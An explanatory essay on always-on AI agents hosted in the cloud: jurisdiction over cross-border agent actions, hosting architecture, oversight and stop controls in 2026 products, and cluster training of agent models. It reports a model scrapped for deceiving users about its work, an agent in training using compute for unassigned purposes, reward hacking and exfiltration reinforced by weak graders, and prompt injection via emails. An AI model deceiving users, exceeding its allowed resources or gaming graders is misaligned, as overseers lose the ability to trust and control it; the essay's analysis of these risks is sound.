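# Cloud Computing and AI Systems That Run Continuously Across Borders

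## What keeps an AI system running, and whose law applies to it

Cloud computing is the renting of computing power, storage and networking from companies that run data centres. An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. An agent running in the cloud can keep working for days after the person who started it has stopped attending to it. It can also act on computers in countries where neither that person nor the machines running it are located. This makes it hard to say who can see what the agent is doing, who can stop it, which state's law applies and who is responsible for any damage.

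The word "agent" has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 widely used products without defining the term. To be included, a product had to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer as well as converse, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. The survey uses words such as "choose" as shorthand for computation, without implying human-like intention.

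### One request, three countries

Suppose a shop owner in Brazil asks an agent to watch a Japanese wholesaler's website and order forty lamps when the price falls below a set figure. The model runs in a data centre in the United States, a likely location because the country has more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026).

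The shop owner is the deployer, the person who puts the system to work for her own purposes. The developer is the company that trained the model before the shop owner used it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, using data or trial and reward, and runs on large clusters of machines. In this example, the developer also hosts the agent, on machines it rents from a cloud provider. These machines are in one of the provider's regions. A region is a group of data centres in one geographic area. Every step the agent takes requires inference, which means running the trained model to produce an output.

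The request travels from Brazil to the United States as text. Software there splits the text into tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Developers also price their models by the token. A program often called the harness sends the tokens to the model. The model produces more tokens, which form either a reply to the user or a tool call, a request to run a named function on a given input. The harness passes the tool call on, for example to a web browser inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. The browser fetches the wholesaler's page from a server in Japan. The page's text goes back to the model as new input, and the loop repeats as the agent compares the price, then either waits or opens the order form, fills it in and submits it.

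*Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how the harness in the company's hosted agent service uses tools. The harness sends a name and an input, and gets back a string of text. It therefore works the same way whether the sandbox is in the same building or in a customer's private network, which could be in a fourth country.

Japan receives only web requests from an American address. They may contain nothing that points to Brazil or to an AI system. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they indexed do not disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI.

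### Why the machines are rented

The shop owner could run the loop from a laptop, and it would end when she closed the lid. The properties that let it continue are old ones. Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list five features of a cloud service:

- Customers obtain server time and storage automatically, with no human contact at the provider.
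- They reach the service over a network, from ordinary devices.
- Many customers share one pool of machines. A customer generally does not know exactly where the work runs, but may be able to pick a country, state or data centre.
- Capacity grows and shrinks quickly, and to the customer often looks unlimited.
- A meter records use, typically for billing.

Being able to rent a server without speaking to anyone matters more for AI agents than it did for customers in 2011, because it means a program with the right credentials can rent one too.

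Rented storage also protects an AI system's work when machines fail. In Anthropic's first design, the harness, the sandbox and the session log (a running record of everything that has happened) shared one container, an isolated package in which programs run, so the session was lost if the container failed. The engineers then moved the log outside the container. Now, if a harness crashes, the service starts a new one with the session's identifier, and the new harness fetches the log and resumes from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports this to the model as a tool error, and the model can request a replacement built from a standard recipe. Because no harness holds anything that has to survive, the service can run many agents at once by starting many harnesses. Memory, schedules and progress records that outlive any one process are known as durable state. Durable state also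 makes always-on agents possible, which Anthropic describes as running indefinitely and deciding how and when to act over many sessions.

This kind of recovery makes an agent harder to stop. Switching off a machine does not end the agent if another machine can resume from the log, so somebody has to end the session, withdraw the credentials or close the account. Anthropic keeps credentials in a vault that code in the sandbox cannot reach. It says it does this to guard against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, but whoever runs the vault can also cut the agent off by withdrawing them.

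A cloud provider owns the hardware but has limited control over what its customers run on it. In the most basic kind of service, which Mell and Grance call infrastructure as a service, the customer can run any software and controls the operating system, storage and applications, while the provider controls the underlying infrastructure. The provider can measure how much of the service a customer uses far more easily than it can tell what the customer uses it for.

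### Three meanings of "without human interference"

"Without human interference" can mean that nobody approves each of an agent's actions, that nobody is watching it, or that nobody can stop it in time. One of these can be true without the others, and the risks differ a good deal.

Unattended operation, which here means working without approval for each action, is already common. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before each action by default, but users can turn that off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic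 interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues that a legal duty to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. But Anthropic sells the product, and its evidence comes mostly from software engineers, who can test an agent's work in a way that a shop owner cannot test an order an agent has just placed.

It is harder to tell whether anyone is watching an agent, even for the developer. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests to its public API into a single agent's run. When an agent orders a financial trade, the company cannot tell whether the trade is real or simulated. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, but the true share is probably lower because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The company can see more when it hosts the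 agent's loop itself. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a session log from which a whole run can be reconstructed at any point, though the log is of little use for supervising an agent overnight if nobody reads it until morning.

Whether a user can stop an agent in time depends on the agent's design as well as the user's attention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer has activity logs and an off switch, while the agent plans and makes every decision. The switch helps only if somebody notices trouble before the harm is done. The shop owner can probably cancel the order for forty lamps, but she cannot recall a file that the agent has already sent to a stranger. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in its sample irreversible,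 but conceded that a single error among the rarer high-risk actions could still matter. Outsiders often cannot find out whether a product can be stopped in time. The index by Staufer and colleagues documents approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops separately, but it relies on public information, and developers publish so little about safety that 135 of its 240 safety-related entries were blank.

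Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a choice the developer makes, separate from what the model can do. A very capable agent can be built to consult its user before every step, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run unsupervised all day without harming anyone. How long an agent runs is therefore a poor measure of its danger without knowing which tools it has.

People are still involved in all of these cases, and a court looking for a person or a company will find several. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, a view it takes from earlier work by Jovanović and Campbell. The shop owner set the goal and is billed through an account with the developer, who is billed through an account with the cloud provider. On Anthropic's hosted service, the customer defines the task, the tools and the guardrails,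 and Anthropic runs the loop.

### Which states can claim the act

If the wholesaler's site rejects the order, and the agent bypasses a login page and copies a confidential price list, which state's law does this break?

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, things and events. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a report by European and Chinese lawyers, sets out how customary international law limits that authority. Customary international law grows from what states consistently do and accept as binding. A state that wants to apply its law to foreigners abroad needs a recognised link to the conduct.

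Territory is the usual basis for applying a state's law to an act. Under subjective territoriality, a state may claim an act that began on its soil and finished elsewhere. Brazil can argue that the act began with the shop owner's instruction, and the United States that it began with the model's tool call. Under objective territoriality, a state may claim an act that began abroad and was completed on its soil. Japan has that claim because the computer the agent entered is there.

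Nationality gives Brazil a second claim, over the shop owner. It gives the United States another claim, over the developer, if the developer is an American company. The model has no nationality, so this ground applies only to the people and companies around it. Japan might also claim jurisdiction because the victim is Japanese, although states have mainly used the victim's nationality in cases of terrorism and attacks on officials. Two other grounds cover threats to a state's vital interests and crimes, such as genocide, that any state may prosecute. Neither applies to a stolen price list, but the first would apply to an attack on a power grid.

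A country that had no part in the request can still claim jurisdiction because of the effects there. If the price list leaked and ruined a retailer in South Korea, Korea could base its claim on that damage even though no element of the offence took place on its territory. States widely accept this reasoning in competition law. Outside economic law, van Benthem and colleagues find it disputed, partly because nobody has settled how large an effect must be, and because online almost anything can be said to affect almost anything else.

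Legislators also impose duties on companies based on the markets they serve. The EU's data protection regulation covers firms anywhere in the world that process EU residents' personal data, and scholars often classify it as a form of effects jurisdiction. Brazil could likewise regulate the American developer because it sells to Brazilians, regardless of what the agent did in Japan.

Server location is the weakest of these links. An operator can choose a region for its lenient law, and a cloud service may split one job among servers in several countries, making it hard for a regulator to tell where the processing happened. Van Benthem and colleagues add that the host country may have little interest in conduct that only passed through its servers, and they see states relying instead on where the act was completed.

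So at least three states can claim jurisdiction over the same intrusion, and no customary rule ranks their claims. States could weigh one another's interests and hold back, but each would decide for itself whether it had shown enough restraint. They could also rank the grounds for jurisdiction, but van Benthem and colleagues doubt that any ranking could avoid being arbitrary, since the state where the conduct took place is not always the one it hurt. They consider treaties or joint institutions viable, though negotiators would still have to agree on which state prevails in which case. Even that agreement would not settle the outcome because, as Turner observes, existing liability rules often fit intangible, autonomous software badly.

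### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state's power to make rules for conduct abroad is much wider than its power to enforce them there. In the classic case on this point, *Lotus* (France v. Turkey, 1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another's territory unless some rule permits it. Japan can make it a crime to break into a Japanese computer from anywhere in the world, but its police may not enter an American data centre to switch off an AI agent that does so unless the United States consents, in the particular case or by treaty.

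Getting a state's consent takes time. Van Benthem and colleagues note that the formal channels, known as mutual legal assistance, are often too slow even for collecting electronic evidence, and that investigators sometimes do not know which state to ask. Some governments try to avoid this difficulty by requiring companies to store and process data inside the country, which brings heavy compliance costs and barriers to trade. That would not necessarily help Japan here, because the price list was already in Japan and the agent was abroad.

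States more often get around the limits on enforcing their law abroad by giving orders to a company within their reach. If a cloud provider has an office in Tokyo, Japan can order that office to produce data it holds in the United States. It remains unsettled whether such an order counts as enforcement on foreign soil, and the legal debate has dealt mainly with access to evidence. An order to shut down a running agent goes further than an order to produce data, because it changes what a foreign machine does rather than only copying what it holds. It would also have to arrive quickly. Anthropic reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and in so short a time only those who control the account, the credentials or the machines can intervene.

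## Always-on agents sold as a cloud service

An agent that works for a year does so in short bursts, and no program runs during the long gaps between them. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for companies that want to offer such agents to their customers, uses "always on" to describe the user's experience. The agent is inactive most of the time, when it uses no tokens and exists only as stored records.

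### The sleep-and-wake cycle

Suppose the shop owner in Brazil moves her price watch from a laptop to a hosted service of this kind. At nine each morning a timer goes off, which the service treats as an event. The service opens a session and loads what earlier sessions saved. The model checks the wholesaler's page as before, and stops if the lamps still cost too much. Before the process ends, the software saves the price and the time of the check to storage. Anthropic calls this whole sequence a run. The agent is then inactive until the next timer, and the cycle can repeat for years because it has no end date.

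Cloudflare rents out computing on its own global network. *Long-running agents*, part of its developer documentation, also describes an agent as existing all the time but running only now and then. An inspector who listed every program running in the data centre would miss the agent between runs. Finding it, or stopping it for good, requires knowing which database holds its records and which events will start it again.

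### Five parts and what goes wrong without them

Around the loop, Anthropic's guide places an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The event inbox is a list, kept in a database, of events that should wake the agent. Every source, whether a timer, a background job or a webhook (a message that one web service automatically sends another when something happens), adds its events to the list, and a separate worker program takes events from it and starts the runs. Anthropic warns that if sources start the agent directly, two events arriving together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. For example, if the wholesaler sent a price alert just as the nine o'clock timer went off, two runs could each find no order on record and each order forty lamps. The inbox records the status of each event, so an event whose run crashed is still on record, and the software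 can discard duplicates.

Timers wake the agent when no outside event does. An ordinary timer exists only in memory and is lost when the program stops, so an agent that relied on one might never wake. Cloudflare therefore keeps schedules in a database, and its platform starts the agent when a scheduled task is due. Its sample agent, which manages a project, checks deadlines at nine every morning and progress every half hour. The code that schedules the morning check runs each time the agent starts, so Cloudflare marks it as safe to repeat. Otherwise, every restart could add another morning check.

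An agent's memory carries facts from one run to the next, such as whether yesterday's run ordered the lamps. Without it, the agent would start each morning with no record of earlier runs.

Permissions determine in advance what a run may do while its user is away. Without them, a run that needs approval overnight could wait indefinitely or go ahead without it. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, when background work by Grok Bot, xAI's always-on agent, requires approval, the request expires after 30 minutes and the agent does not take the action.

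The outbox handles the agent's output. A chatbot's answer appears in the window where the user asked the question, but an agent's run may end at night when no window is open, so its result must be stored and then sent through some channel. The outbox can also hold messages back. Grok Bot keeps emails from its scheduled routines as drafts until the user presses Send, but it sends an email the user requested in chat once an automated review allows it.

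### Three ways to survive a restart

Hosting companies differ in how much of the agent they keep between runs, and Cloudflare keeps the least. Its agents hibernate after about two minutes without work and then use no computing power. A web request, an email, a call from another program or a stored alarm wakes them. A crash, a software update or a resource limit can also shut an agent down in the middle of a task. Whatever the agent wrote to its database survives, including its schedules, but variables in memory, running timers and unanswered requests to other servers are lost.

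The programmer therefore has to decide what to save and when. For a task that must survive a crash, Cloudflare provides a function that marks the task in the database as under way and lets the program save intermediate results. After a restart, a recovery routine receives the last saved result and continues from there. For work that lasts hours or days, the agent should instead start the job elsewhere, hibernate, and wake when the job signals that it has finished.

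Google's ordinary Cloud Run service shuts programs down when requests stop and adds copies when requests increase, which suits a website but not a personal agent that must run as exactly one copy. *Deploy personal AI agents with Cloud Run instances* (Pei and Robertson, 2026) announces a preview of a version that runs a single copy for up to seven days at a time, restarts it automatically by default, and keeps its web address the same across restarts. The announcement's main example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that many people first run on a laptop.

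An agent built for a laptop needs little rewriting to run this way. But an agent that works for months will restart many times, and it must save its progress before each restart. Saboo and Dong (2026) warn in a Google tutorial, *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, that programs on Cloud Run can restart unexpectedly and lose any session held only in memory.

Cognition runs each session of its coding agent, Devin, in a separate virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. When the agent has to wait for a test result or a reviewer's comment, Cognition copies the machine's memory, running processes and files to storage and shuts the machine down. When the result or comment arrives, the session resumes where it left off. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) argues that containers are less secure because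 they share the core of one operating system, so a compromised session could reach the files and credentials of others. It also argues that containers offer no reliable way to save and restore a session's full state. Cognition says that building its own virtual machines took more than a year, but it has an interest in persuading customers that the work is too hard to do themselves. Anthropic's hosted service, described in the previous section, can use disposable containers because it keeps the session log outside them.

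A snapshot preserves half-finished work that no programmer thought to save, such as a test server the agent had started, whereas a log or checkpoint restores only what somebody arranged to record. But a snapshot does not include anything that happened after the host took it. Grok Bot's computers also keep their files on a durable disk, and xAI's *Grok Bot security* warns that rebuilding a computer from its last saved data can lose very recent changes.

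None of these methods fully protects against a crash between an action and the record of it. Suppose the agent orders forty lamps, the wholesaler accepts the order, and the machine fails before the software records it. The restarted agent finds no record of the order and places another, so the shop owner receives eighty lamps. Programmers guard against this with an idempotency key, a unique label on a request that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it. Cloudflare offers such keys for jobs that arrive at an agent, since services that send webhooks may deliver the same one twice. A key prevents the duplicate lamp order only if the wholesaler's site also checks it. If the site does not, the agent should check the order history before ordering.

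Stored state is also only as available as the region that holds it, as the Amazon outage of October 2025 showed.

### Why agents do not reread everything

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software has to send all the necessary information each time. The simplest method is to add every message and tool result to a single history and send all of it with every call. Saboo and Dong say this works for a five-minute exchange but fails over weeks. Their example is an agent that helps a new employee start work. It sends a welcome packet, waits days for signed documents, has another agent set up accounts, waits again for a laptop to arrive, and finally sends a schedule for the first day.

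The cost of rereading grows faster than the history does. Suppose each turn adds 500 tokens and the model rereads the whole history every turn. It reads 500 tokens on the first turn, 1,000 on the second, and a total of 500 × N(N+1)/2 after N turns. Over 1,000 turns, that is about 250 million tokens, which would cost about $1,000 at an assumed price of $4 per million. If the model instead read a fixed summary of 5,000 tokens each turn, it would read 5 million tokens for $20. Doubling the number of turns would roughly quadruple the cost of rereading the history and double the cost of reading the summary. Discounts for text the model has recently read would narrow the gap.

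A long history also causes mistakes. Old tool results and repeated instructions pile up, and the model starts to lose track of which step it has reached. Saboo and Dong report that a model given the whole history at once after a pause of several days frequently hallucinates past steps, including approvals that nobody gave. They base this on engineering experience and give no measurements. If they are right, an unattended agent may spend money or send documents without permission, which is more serious than requesting an approval again because the first one was lost.

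Their remedy is to store the agent's position explicitly. The onboarding agent has six named states, from START to COMPLETED. When a tool finishes its step, it writes the next state to a database, and the software inserts the current state into the model's instructions on every call. Saboo and Dong claim that this prevents the agent from skipping a step, but their sample code doesn't guarantee that. It instructs the model to follow the order, but the function that sends the welcome packet changes the state without checking the current one. If each tool could run only from the correct state, the order would hold even when the model made a mistake.

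Anthropic's hosted service keeps the full history in a session log but does not send all of it to the model. The text that a model can read at one time is its context window. When the window fills up, the harness can replace older messages with a shorter version. Because the log keeps the original messages, the model can still fetch selected parts, such as the events just before a particular moment. People can inspect the complete log, but to understand why the model acted as it did, they need to know which parts it had in view.

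The hosting software has to change as models do. aicentral's *The Agentic Runtime* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's harness periodically cleared the window. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the clearing became unnecessary.

### What it costs to keep an agent going

Hibernation makes very large numbers of agents affordable. Cloudflare gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day. On ordinary servers, the customer would pay for 10,000 machines around the clock. With hibernation, only about 100 agents are active at any moment.

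That figure is an average, and it depends on the agents waking at different times. If they woke independently and at random, the number running at once would rarely leave the range from 70 to 130. But people like to schedule things on the hour. If all 10,000 agents ran a nine o'clock check like the one in Cloudflare's sample code, they would all wake together, and the provider would need either a lot of spare capacity or a queue.

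Even an agent that never hibernates is cheap to host. Pei and Robertson give a price of $5.70 for 30 days of continuous running on one shared processor with one gibibyte of memory, or about $70 a year. Anthropic charges for tokens plus eight cents per session-hour, according to aicentral, so a session running all year would cost about $700 on top of token charges.

Inference usually costs far more than hosting. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a run in which the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs $0.24, of which $0.20 is for input and $0.04 for output. An agent that runs every half hour would then cost about $4,200 a year, and one that runs every two minutes would cost about $63,000. These estimates use assumed run sizes and leave out hosting and caching discounts, and a real budget would need current prices.

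On these figures, Google's hosting charge adds less than 2% to the cost of the half-hourly agent. The main decision about cost is therefore how often an agent wakes, and much of the money can go on checks that find nothing new. If the wholesaler offers a webhook that wakes the agent when the lamp price changes, using it would cost far less than checking every two minutes. A cap on token spending also limits how much an agent can do, but it is a crude control because a harmful action may need very few tokens.

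The cost of a given piece of work is falling. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and 40% less on typical workloads. It says always-on agents have become practical both because intelligence is cheaper and because newer models are better at judging when to check in with the user. These are the company's claims about products it sells.

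Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you* explains how OpenAI charges for dots, the always-on agents in ChatGPT. A subscriber to the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, gets one dot. Talking to the dot doesn't count against the plan's usage limit, but after an introductory month any work it does counts, including work it starts without being asked.

### The products of 2026

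Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for other companies' developers, on April 8, 2026. Within a week it added routines to Claude Code. A routine combines an instruction, a code repository and a trigger, and it runs on Anthropic's machines even when the developer's laptop is closed. Programmers have long scheduled scripts to run at night, but a script typically halts at an unexpected error. A routine tries other approaches, according to aicentral. This makes it more useful but harder to predict from its instructions. *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic added scheduled runs to Managed Agents in June.

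Products for the general public followed in late summer. *OpenAI dots ra mắt 2026 giúp ChatGPT tự động làm việc* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Soha, dates the test release of Grok Bot to August 11 and the launch of Meta's Muse to September 8. Muse was available only in the United States, with a free version and plans at $20 and $100 a month. OpenAI introduced dots on September 29. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can use more than 4,000 connected apps.

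Google announced its Gemini agent on October 8. It runs in Google's cloud and can create temporary sub-agents that work together over several days, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026). TechRadar's *Google reveals Gemini Agents* adds that the agents can run on Anthropic's models, and that Google offered them at first only in a private preview for selected customers. In *Nine agents now work while you sleep*, Dimache (2026) counted nine such products launched or substantially updated during the year, including Amazon Quick and Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot.

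At launch OpenAI did not offer dots to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. It has since extended them to those places and to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Dots are also now on by default for large organisations, whereas in September they were a beta feature that an Enterprise administrator had to switch on.

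### Who approves, who can look and who can stop it

How much approval a dot needs depends on who started the work. When nobody has asked for anything, a dot may do what OpenAI calls proactive research. It can read connected sources such as a calendar or an inbox and save private notes, but its research tools cannot send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports from OpenAI's help pages that neither the user's rules nor the dot can lift these limits. For work the user has assigned, the dot may use its browser and cloud computer. If a hidden instruction in an email got into one of these private notes, it could influence assigned work later, and the safety checks on that work would have to catch it.

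OpenAI says that the user reviews and approves every purchase. Its own payment service hides the card details from the dot and the seller. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* points out that a dot can also make an approved purchase with a card the user has already saved on a shop's website, and advises users to set one spending rule for every method of payment. Grok Bot is less strict, since its agent can fill in a card that a member has saved in its vault without a separate approval at each checkout.

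For other actions, xAI uses a second model, called Auto Review, which checks what the agent is about to do and either allows it or asks the user. Most actions go ahead without a question. xAI acknowledges that Auto Review does not check some actions, such as the agent's changes to its own memory and most changes to settings. Members can turn Auto Review off unless an administrator enforces it, an option available only to Enterprise customers.

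Permission requests from a background agent that expire after half an hour are safe in one respect, because an unanswered request counts as refused. But work stalls overnight, and a user who finds the same expired request every morning has a reason to press "Always allow". With Claude's scheduled tasks, the user reviews the work at the end. In Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox*, the agent reads new mail every hour and drafts replies, but Gmail users still have to review and send each draft.

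Records of an agent's actions are often harder to get than approval prompts. A dot's activity page sorts its work into tasks in progress, scheduled and completed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. But at launch, users could not view or edit the dot's individual memories, and disconnecting an app did not erase what the dot had already saved from it.

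Grok Bot's audit log covers administrative events, such as a member creating an agent or an administrator changing somebody's access. A separate system can record the agent's actions, including the commands it runs, and keeps those records for 90 days. xAI offers both only to Enterprise customers and leaves action recording off by default. A small business on a self-serve plan has neither, though its agent can do many of the same things. Cognition sets a higher standard for companies that run hundreds of coding agents. It says every action should go into an audit trail that reveals tampering, and each session should have only the permissions of the engineer who started it.

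Stopping an agent can mean halting the current run, cancelling future ones or taking away its access, and a single button seldom does all of these. An Enterprise administrator can terminate a Grok Bot computer, which ends whatever is running on it. The disk is kept, and the member's next session starts a fresh computer. xAI says that terminating the computer does not remove access. To remove access, the administrator has to remove the member from the team or turn Grok Bot off for the member's group, and also end the member's sessions in the company's login system. Changes to the list of websites that agents may visit reach running computers within about a minute and sleeping ones when they next wake.

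Resetting a dot goes further, since it deletes the dot's scheduled tasks, conversations and saved memories. But a user who resets a dot because it did something wrong also deletes the conversations that would help explain what happened. OpenAI's systems can also pause or stop a dot when they detect malicious instructions or behaviour.

The best available guide to the controls Google might offer for Gemini Agents is a related product, Workspace Studio, in which customers build automated flows. In August Google (2026) described a dashboard for these flows. Administrators can suspend every flow or withdraw a single permission from one flow, such as access to stored files, and they can open the page for doing this directly from an audit log entry. They can also require a person to confirm any step that shares data outside the organisation. At first the dashboard showed only newly created flows,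 not those already running. Google may well give Gemini Agents similar controls, but they would also have to apply to the sub-agents that an agent creates.

Outsiders have none of these controls, and what they can see depends on the identity the agent uses. Grok Bot acts as the signed-in member and has no identity of its own. Its computers are in the United States, and their traffic normally comes from internet addresses that all customers share. A member can instead send the traffic through a desktop computer at home or at work, so that it appears to come from that computer's address. If the shop owner did this, the wholesaler in Japan would see an ordinary customer in Brazil and have no sign that a machine in the United States was doing the shopping. Google lets companies give Gemini Agents their own email addresses, calendars and file storage, which should make it easier to tell an agent's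 work from a person's. The supplier's contract determines who pays when the work goes wrong.

### How reliable are they?

Most public claims about how well these products work come from the companies that sell them. OpenAI says it has made dots faster and more reliable since September, and less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. That last change could reflect better judgement about when to ask, or just a tendency to ask less often. Pei and Robertson quote a customer, the investment bank OffDeal, which found Google's runtime very reliable and reports that it cut slow starts by 88%. Those results are evidence about the hosting, but little evidence of whether the agent did its work properly. Cognition also chose to publish a figure for its own agents, reporting that the Brazilian bank Itaú completed software migrations five to six times faster with them.

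Independent accounts are so far anecdotal. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer tried a dot and was impressed. His dot declined a radio request that clashed with his calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped fill in an insurance form by finding the lease and checking budget documents. Shipper (2026) also tested the new products and published his account, *Vibe Check*, on the day of the launch. Trials this short cannot show how a dot performs over months of unattended work. Nobody appears to have published an independent count of how often any of these agents finishes a task correctly, misses an event or acts without permission.

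One reason for caution is that an agent may misreport its own work. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots launched on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is much better aligned. If a model deceives users in this way, they can check its account only against a record that the hosting software makes at each tool call. When an agent works through the night, its own summary may be all that the user reads in the morning.

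## Training agents on large clusters, and Alibaba's ROME model

The models in these products learn to work alone through training. Pretraining gives a model its general command of language and code. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model practises long tasks and software scores the results. Both stages use large clusters of machines. In late 2025 a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported that an agent in training had used some of those machines for purposes nobody had given it.

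### Pretraining on machines that keep failing

In pretraining, the model reads text and predicts each next token. The software compares each prediction with the actual token and calculates the gradient, the set of changes to every parameter that would reduce the error. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters and reads trillions of tokens, so developers split the work across thousands of graphics processors (GPUs).

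*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains language models on large clusters. Several thousand GPUs hold one complete copy of the model, called a replica, and each replica works through its own share of the text. After each step, which takes about 20 seconds, the replicas add their gradients together and all make the same change to their copies of the model.

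In most such systems, the failure of a single GPU stops the whole run. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's complete state. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting pretraining performance, lists a checkpoint's contents as the parameters, the state of the optimizer (the program that decides how large each change should be) and the seeds of the random number generators. After a failure, the software loads the latest checkpoint and repeats any work done since. With hourly checkpoints, the run would lose an average of half an hour of work per failure, plus the time to restart.

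*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper, reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Training still ran more than 90% of the time. Midday heat changed its speed by 1–2%.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers still usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand, because the software had no automatic recovery. In *LLM360 K2* (2025), the team trained on 480 GPUs in 60 servers and had hardware trouble almost every week. It kept four spare servers ready, and when a server failed, the team swapped in a spare and relaunched the job from the last checkpoint.

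Meta has since automated much of this. Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and spent 95–97% of its time training. If each server holds eight GPUs, the job was interrupted about nine times a day. On the same assumption, Llama 3's training had about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The newer cluster was therefore more reliable per machine, but it was interrupted slightly more often overall because it was twice the size.

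At 100,000 GPUs, restarting everything after each failure wastes a lot of time. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes and the restart time at 10, which leaves 8 minutes in every 18, or 44%, for training. The 18-minute figure is rough. It implies almost three times as many failures per server as the smaller job had, and the paper calls it an estimate in one place and production data in another.

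Meta lets the healthy replicas continue while the broken one restarts. The returning replica copies the latest checkpoint from other GPUs and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed, after which all the replicas match again. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. The team checked the effect on the model's quality with only 256 GPUs, found no significant harm, and extrapolated to larger clusters.

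Some faults damage the model without stopping the machine. On the 32,000-GPU job, Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recorded 38,236 failures with a clear error signal and 5,948 without one during three months on 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance's software detected the silent failures from sudden jumps in the training statistics, after the damage had begun. Training was still effective for 97% of the period, so high uptime is weak evidence that the model is learning properly.

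A state can locate a pretraining run of this size more easily than it can locate a working agent. Meta's cluster spans several buildings, but they are close together because messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack. A government that wants to inspect such a run therefore has a site to visit. US proposals to make cloud providers identify their customers emphasize very large training runs.

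### Learning by trial and score

*Let It Flow* (2025), the Alibaba team's technical report on its open-source agent model, ROME, describes in detail how reinforcement learning turns a language model into an agent. Each practice task is a package containing a written instruction, a recipe for building a sandbox and a set of tests. For example, a package might contain an online shop's software with a faulty checkout page, and tests that pass only when the page works.

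The training loop begins with the rollout, in which many copies of the model attempt tasks in separate sandboxes. Each copy reads files, edits code and runs commands. The complete record of an attempt is called a trajectory. A grader then scores each trajectory, for example 1 if the checkout works and 0 if it does not. The training software adjusts the parameters to make actions from high-scoring attempts more likely, sends the new parameters to the copies, and the loop repeats.

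In the simplest version of this method, called REINFORCE, the change to the parameters is proportional to R × ∇ log p, where R is the score, p is the probability the model gave to the actions it took, and ∇ log p is the direction of change that would make those actions more probable. A score of 0 leaves the parameters unchanged. ROME's variant assigns credit to whole chunks of interaction with the sandbox rather than to single tokens, as many methods do, and the team reports that this made training on long tasks more stable.

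The score reflects only what the grader checks. Suppose one attempt repairs the checkout page, and another repairs it but also copies the customer list to an outside server. If the tests cover only the checkout page, both attempts score 1, and training makes both the repair and the copying more likely. Tests can also be badly written, and *Let It Flow* warns that an agent may then learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses without solving the task. The team filters its practice data with simple rules, a second model acting as judge, and a trial run in a sandbox. Human experts then audit a sample. The team trained ROME on more than a million trajectories, probably too many for the experts to read in full.

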